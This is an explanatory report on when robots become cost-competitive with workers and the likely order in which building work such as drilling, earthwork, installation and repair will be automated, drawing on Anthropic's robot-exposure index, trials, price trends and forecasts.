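Anthropic compared the yearly cost of a robot with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work, so the comparison accounts for slow robots. According to 中村, the costs include purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision. Anthropic found robots cost-competitive in 0.3% of job tasks, which make up less than 1% of the work that robots can do, measured in working time. The researchers also used Claude to estimate the costs, so the 0.3% figure rests on estimates rather than measurements of what firms have paid.

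Packing is one of the jobs in which robots can compete on cost, because the movements repeat all day, the machine stays in one place, and the volume is large enough to spread the cost of integration over many boxes.

The cost comparison is much less favourable to robots in welding. 최 reports that automating the lifting, climbing and inspection as well as the seams would cost about five times as much as employing a welder.

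This estimate is for automating the whole job, but a firm can automate just part of it. Suppose a welder costs $80,000 a year and spends 40% of the week welding seams. Machines for the whole job would cost about $400,000 a year. A robot that only welded seams would leave the rest of the job to the welder, and it would be worth buying if it cost less than $32,000 a year per welder, including supervision.

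### Forty years or twelve

Anthropic forecasts that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for the cost-competitive share to reach 10%. After 40 years of 3% falls, prices would be at 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30% of today's level. How soon they get there depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in price | Years to reach 30% of today's price | Years to reach a fifth of today's price |
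|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

The last column applies to the welding case, in which the total cost would have to fall by four-fifths to match a worker's.

최 reports that a further 20% fall in prices, which would take about seven years at the past rate, would raise the share only to 0.8%. Most of the growth to 10% would come later, as prices fell from 80% to 30% of today's level. Slow adoption over the next few years would therefore be consistent with a forecast of much wider use later.

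The calculation holds wages fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot prices fell by 3%, robots would reach the same cost relative to workers in about 30 years. But rising wages would also make the robots' supervisors more expensive.

A bigger problem for construction is that the robot's price is only part of the cost. If the drilling robot's price fell to 30% of today's, the cost per hole would drop from $3.44 to $3.00 on the long projects and from $7.94 to $7.50 on the short ones. Even if the robot were free, each hole on the short projects would cost $7.31, far more than drilling by hand.

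### What prices have done lately

Small humanoids have quickly become cheap. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 model at about $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at about $5,900 in 2025. Because these are different machines, the gap doesn't measure how fast the price of a given capability is falling. A robot like the R1 can carry a camera around a building site, as one did in Nossa's trial, but it can't do Digit's job.

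The price of a working humanoid has changed much less. Sankar found a 2025 sale of five Digit robots for $1.05 million, or $210,000 each, so the planned price of $200,000 is about 5% lower.

Agility expects its costs to fall much faster. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and the company aims to cut this to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. It also projects up to 25,000 robots in service in 2035. If each robot lasts five years, a fleet of that size would require building an average of about 5,000 a year from 2031 to 2035. The company might therefore reach the $75,000 target well before 2035 but miss the $30,000 one.

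Customers would save proportionally less than Agility. If the cost of parts fell 80%, to $30,000, and Agility passed on the whole $120,000 saving, the five-year cost of a purchased Digit would fall 30%, from $400,000 to $280,000. At 2,000 hours a year, the hourly cost would drop from $40 to $28.

The five-year life is also uncertain. Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects the write-off was for older robots that it retired early. If a purchased Digit lasted three years instead of five, its cost at 2,000 hours a year would rise from $40 to about $55 an hour.

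### Small firms and fixed costs

Maja Svanberg and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the robot index based on abilities, had already studied how much exposed work would be worth automating with computer vision, which is software that interprets images. In a 2024 paper, they estimated what it would cost to build and run a system accurate enough for each task, then compared this with the wages a firm pays for the task. They found that automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks exposed to computer vision.

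One study's example is a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients and food quality. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and run. The cost estimate is probably out of date, since general AI models can now inspect many kinds of image without special training. But the reasoning still holds for machines that a firm has to buy and set up.

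A small electrical contractor has the same problem. Suppose it employs five electricians who cost $100,000 each and spend 15% of their time drilling ceilings. Drilling costs the firm $75,000 a year. A robot with the speed in the example would save about 55% of that, or $42,000, but its hardware and maintenance alone would cost $45,000. A contractor with 15 electricians would have enough drilling to keep the robot busy, and would save money if its projects were long.

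Svanberg and colleagues suggested that a supplier could spread the cost by selling computer vision as a service to many firms. Hiring out drilling robots could help small contractors in the same way, but less effectively. Software can serve a thousand bakeries at once, while a robot has to be moved from one contractor to the next, and each move adds to the cost.

### Can AI make integration cheaper?

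In 2022, Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of MIT studied why many American manufacturers had so few robots and identified integration as the main barrier. A factory that makes small batches of different parts may have to refit or reprogram a robot for each batch, and a contractor may have to do the same for each building. In the drilling example, integration makes up only 10% of the yearly cost on long projects but 42% on short ones, where it is the largest cost.

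AI could reduce the software-writing part of this cost. In November 2025, Ilie and colleagues described the first round of Project Fetch, in which two teams programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team without it, and only the team with Claude made substantial progress towards a robot that fetched the ball by itself. By the June 2026 round, Claude alone was far faster than either team. AI can therefore probably shorten the first stage of integration, which is getting an unfamiliar robot to work at all.

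The experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of integration. Anthropic reported that the models still had trouble moving the ball precisely. None of the tasks required the models to develop low-level control, the software that governs how a robot's motors move. A robot that fits anchors or tightens terminals needs both precision and good low-level control. People must also spend time collecting the task-specific training data that Epoch AI found necessary for harder tasks. Project Fetch measured speed on a few tasks, but not the cost of making a robot reliable over thousands of holes, which a contractor would also have to pay.

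In the drilling example, if AI halved the cost of integration, the cost on short projects would fall from $7.94 to $6.27 a hole. If AI removed the integration cost entirely, a hole would cost $4.60, still slightly more than drilling by hand. The remaining costs are mostly physical or human, such as transporting the robot, setting it up and paying the operator.

Supervision is the other cost that better AI could reduce. If one operator could look after two robots on the same floor, the short-project cost without integration would fall to $3.60 a hole, and drilling by robot would be cheaper than drilling by hand even on a five-day job. Each robot would have to work for long periods without help, but on the upper floors in Dubai, the robot ran for less than half the day.

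## In what order physical work is likely to be automated

Whether a drilling robot pays for itself depends mostly on how many holes a project needs, which exposure scores don't record. The simplest forecast still uses exposure alone and assumes that the most exposed work will be automated first. On Anthropic's index, robots would take over packing and driving early, and nursing and general repair late. An Anthropic representative told 최 that physical automation would probably appear first in transport and logistics, because robots are already used there. Existing use of robots is better evidence that a kind of work will be automated early than a high exposure score is.

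### What the simple forecast takes for granted

For the forecast to hold, robots must be able to do the work where people now do it. They must also become cheaper than workers in roughly the order of the scores, buyers must want them for those tasks, and the law must allow them.

Robots may be unable to do an exposed task in the places where people do it now. For example, if robots can cook only on a food factory's production line, a school can buy meals from the factory but can't have a robot cook in its own kitchen.

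Cost can reverse the order implied by exposure scores. Anthropic found that workers exposed to robots tend to be lower paid, so the robots have to undercut low wages. A robot that did an hour's worth of human work for $35 would save money for a firm whose electricians cost $50 an hour and lose money for one whose packers cost $25. A high volume of work can make automation worthwhile despite low pay, as it does in packing, but exposure scores include neither volume nor pay.

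Demand may speed up the automation of work that ranks low for exposure. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, describes robots as one answer to labour shortages and ageing populations. China, which expects a sharp fall in population within a generation, accounts for more than half of the robots now being installed worldwide. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a government in 2036 sending humanoids into understaffed care homes to carry meals, restock cupboards and collect laundry. Nursing is among the least exposed jobs on Anthropic's index, but most of these chores are fetching and carrying, and a shortage of staff could lead to their being automated sooner. Demand gives firms a reason to pay for development, but a robot must also be safe to leave with a frail resident, and Rachman and colleagues write that their scenario will stay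 fiction without better robot safety.

Safety and liability rules mostly favour using robots in places that a firm controls. On a fenced earthworks site, the contractor can train everyone who enters and decide where they walk. In an occupied flat, a robot may meet a child or a visitor whom nobody has briefed, and its mistakes damage someone else's property. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This gives robot makers a reason to sell to firms with controlled sites, such as quarries, before selling to landlords.

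Some trades also require a qualified person to take responsibility for the work. In Britain, anyone who repairs gas boilers for a living must be on the Gas Safe Register. Under that rule, a robot could help the engineer but not replace them. Other rules favour automation. Limits on workers' exposure to silica dust, for example, make it more expensive to drill concrete by hand.

### Fifty years of evidence

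The best historical support for the simple forecast is Anthropic's 50-year comparison, in which more exposed jobs declined more, though offshoring also hurt many of those jobs. Anthropic's March 2026 study notes that research on industrial robots and employment has reached opposing conclusions. Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses in the United States. In a 2018 paper comparing industries in 17 countries, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

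Hindsight is another problem because Claude helped to grade the tasks, and its training data include information on which jobs robots entered. A stricter test would give raters only the robotics literature of 1976 and check whether the jobs they graded as exposed declined afterwards.

The same research gives a pace. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't do. This is 2% of the remainder, not two percentage points of all physical work, so the yearly gain shrinks as the remainder does:

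remainder after t years = remainder today × 0.98ᵗ

Today, 26% of physical work is beyond any robot, even in a purpose-built setting. If that share shrinks by 2% a year, it would halve in about 34 years (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5), falling to 21% in 2036 and 13% in 2060. The same formula run backwards implies that robots could already do about 29% of physical work in 1976, which is plausible only because work on specially designed factory lines counts.

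The pace is weak evidence about building sites for the same reason. The table below gives the average yearly gain needed to reach today's shares, assuming that robots could do none of the work in 1976. If they could already do some of it, the true average was lower.

| Where robots can do the work | Share of physical work today | Highest possible average gain since 1976, as a share of the remainder |
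|---|---|---|
| Any setting, including purpose-built | 74% | 2.7% a year |
| Structured workplace or harder | 24% | 0.5% a year |
| Unstructured setting | 2% | 0.04% a year |

Most of the progress has therefore been in places designed around robots. At 0.04% a year, halving the work that robots can't do in unstructured settings would take more than 1,700 years, which is not a believable forecast. Driverless cars account for much of the 2% and are recent, so progress has sped up and the average understates the current rate. Still, the slow average is a reason not to apply the 34-year figure to work on roofs, in trenches or in old houses.

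### Three rival forecasts

Many roboticists expect robots to spread slowly. If harder tasks still need their own training data, as Epoch AI found, every new task is a separate project. Firms also have to build and install robots one at a time, as 中村 points out. Some researchers also doubt the basic approach. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, said the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. In January, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

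LeCun made his claim before the autumn's results, in which a general-purpose model briefly led a robot-control benchmark. Those results weaken his claim, though benchmark tasks are much easier than a day's work. If the slow view is right, automation will mostly spread outward from the sites where robots are already profitable, and volume will matter more than exposure.

Progress could be faster if AI does much of the robotics research. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone failed at the preliminary step of connecting to a robot dog. Ten months later, Opus 4.7 was faster than every human team in the tests by Ilie and colleagues. Anthropic describes a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models largely work alone. If AI raised the yearly gain from 2% of the remainder to 5%, halving the remainder would take 14 years instead of 34, and at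 10% it would take less than seven. 中村 reports that Anthropic also calculated a scenario with faster progress, but held wages and the content of jobs fixed. That assumption becomes less realistic the faster robots improve.

Faster AI research would probably change the order in which physical tasks are automated, as well as the pace. Software already handles the reasoning in some robots' tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of Figure, which has connected its humanoid robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Automation would speed up most for tasks where robots are limited by recognition and planning, and least where the limit is strength, reach or touch. Finding faults in an old house requires both kinds of ability, so AI could change repair work early even if robots take much longer to do it.

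The slow and fast views differ largely over transfer, meaning how well robots can apply learned skills to new tasks. According to *Media Monitor*, today's most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but will probably fail on anything outside their training data. Physical Intelligence reported signs that its π0.7 model could combine skills it had learned separately. The model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. Both sides can cite this result, because the model seemed to combine skills but did not finish the task. Repeated tests on new tasks, with the human preparation time recorded, would be more informative than this one example.

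People who expect AI to bring explosive economic growth often argue for a different order, in which heavy industry is automated first. They reason that an AI able to do most computer work could probably also learn to operate machines, as people do by remote control. Physical labour would then be scarce, above all in making robots, chips and electricity, so investors would earn the most by automating mines, steelworks, factories and power stations. Those sites are also new and large enough for owners to design them around machines. Home repairs would be automated late because this industrial expansion hardly needs them.

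Several of the trials fit this pattern. Autonomous machines have operated at a factory site, a water treatment plant, solar farms and on data-centre floors. But these sites also have the most repetitive work, so the slow view predicts automation there equally well. Meta's data centres are a better test, and strong demand there has not yet overcome the difficulty of the cabling. The argument also depends on households having little influence on spending. If they gained from the growth, they would want bathrooms and boilers too, and might pay well for someone to install them.

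### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts have long predicted general-purpose robots too early. A Wall Street analyst told TIME in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's minister of information and communication predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used the caption "Robotics is always about a decade away" for a plot of many such forecasts against the year of each.

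Recent forecasts are just as bold. *Media Monitor* lists three:

- Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would match human-level ability that year.
- Elon Musk expects Tesla to sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000.
- The bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050.

Huang's forecast has little time left to come true. In November, general models controlling a simulated humanoid could still hardly load a dishwasher. Musk and Huang also sell products whose value depends on the forecasts.

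The record of past forecasts is a good reason to doubt dates for household robots, but a weaker reason to doubt progress in general, partly because people who expected nothing to happen rarely published a date. Forecasts for single tasks have sometimes been too pessimistic, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick's doubts about automated excavators seem to have been. Despite their caption, Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the evidence now points to robots arriving. They cite robot models that have learned to handle unfamiliar settings, and a Mars rover route that Claude planned.

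### Moving the task into a factory

Prefabrication, or making parts of a building in a factory, can change the order in which work is automated even if robots don't improve, because it moves tasks into a purpose-built setting.

For the electrician with mixed work, robots could do 10% of the week's work in the places where it now happens. A ceiling robot that could drill anywhere would raise this to 15%. If the contractor instead moved half of the conduit work and half of the wiring to a workshop, where robots could do both under the made-up grades used earlier, the share would rise to 42.5%. Conduit takes 35% of the week and wiring 30%, so the move would add 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 30%, or 32.5 points.

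That figure is generous because someone still has to lift the finished sections into place and join them, which the original week didn't include. Robots might also cost more than people at a workshop bench, so prefabrication could reduce the electrician's site hours even if the workshop had no robots.

Prefabrication can also remove the market for a site robot, so developers of drilling and finishing robots compete with factories as well as with workers. A bathroom unit that arrives tiled, painted and plumbed leaves no joints for a drywall robot to sand. Inserts set into wet concrete remove the need to drill into the ceiling.

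Off-site construction suits buildings with many identical rooms, such as hotels. Even with robots, the units have to fit on a lorry, the design has to be final earlier, and the factory needs steady orders to cover its costs. The method hardly applies to old buildings, except where an owner can replace a whole part instead of mending it. A plumber can swap a boiler and send the old one to a workshop for repair, but still has to remove it on site.

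### A candidate order

The trials, costs and rules suggest an order in which building work is likely to be automated. A kind of work counts as automated here once robots regularly do most of it on ordinary commercial sites and customers pay the full cost. The percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies.

| Place | Work | Chance that it comes before the next row | Observation that would overturn its place |
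|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspection and layout | 70% | Contractors drop walking robots for cameras on hard hats and still mark floors by hand, while excavators without operators become normal |
| 2 | Bulk earthwork | 60% | After two years of paid use, support teams work as many hours as the operators they replaced |
| 3 | Repeated drilling and finishing in new buildings | 60% | Robots fit panels and brackets with little supervision while crews still drill most ceilings by hand |
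| 4 | Repeated installation | 95% | Robots handle ordinary repair calls before they can fit out a new hotel |
| 5 | Repair in occupied buildings | – | A robot completes 30 repair calls that an evaluator drew at random |

If the four judgements were independent, the whole order would have about a 24% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95). The order of the first three rows matters less than the gap between them and the last row.

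Inspection and layout come first because the robot hardly touches the building and its mistakes are usually easy to correct. It can retake a blurred photograph. A wrong line on the floor can be expensive to fix once someone has built a wall on it, but a crew can check the lines first. Inspection here means capturing images and measurements. Deciding whether a beam is safe, and signing for it, will probably stay with people for longer because of liability. The main reason robots might not take over this work first is that workers already walk the site every day and can carry a camera, which is cheaper.

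Placing earthwork ahead of drilling is harder to justify, because contractors have used drilling robots commercially for longer. But the order is based on the share of the work that robots do, not when they were first sold. An excavator that digs by itself can remove most of an operator's labour. If one technician looked after four of them, the labour saving would be 75%, compared with about a third for the ceiling robot in Dubai. Excavators also move large volumes after each set-up, and most other trades work at a distance from them.

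However, machines have been doing paid work without an operator for only a few months, and one serious accident could lead a regulator to require a person in every cab. Adoption may also be slow, as it was in mining, where there were still fewer than 4,000 autonomous haul trucks worldwide about 17 years after the first ones started work.

Among tasks inside buildings, repeated drilling and finishing have the longest record of robot use. More large projects would bring costs down even if the robots did not improve. Short jobs are less suitable because many buildings need too few holes to justify the cost of setting up a robot. If prefabrication took over the large projects, robots would be left with the small ones, where they are most expensive.

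Repeated installation comes later because the robot has to handle parts as well as a tool, and each product has its own fastenings. However, robots already set bolts in lift shafts and place solar panels, and both tasks are ahead of drywall finishing in some respects. Luminous's Australian trials, which run until August 2027, are an early test of solar installation. If the robots meet their target with minimal supervision and need few software changes on the next farm, solar installation belongs beside earthwork in the order. Fitting hundreds of identical sockets in a hotel would still require robots with better hands.

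Repair in occupied buildings is ranked last, with high confidence, because it faces almost every obstacle at once, including hidden faults, one-off visits, residents nearby and rules on who may do the work. A breakthrough in transferring robots' skills to new buildings would narrow the gap with the other rows more than cheaper machines would. A smooth demonstration in a mock-up flat wouldn't be enough to change the order, because the people who built the flat would already know what was behind its walls.
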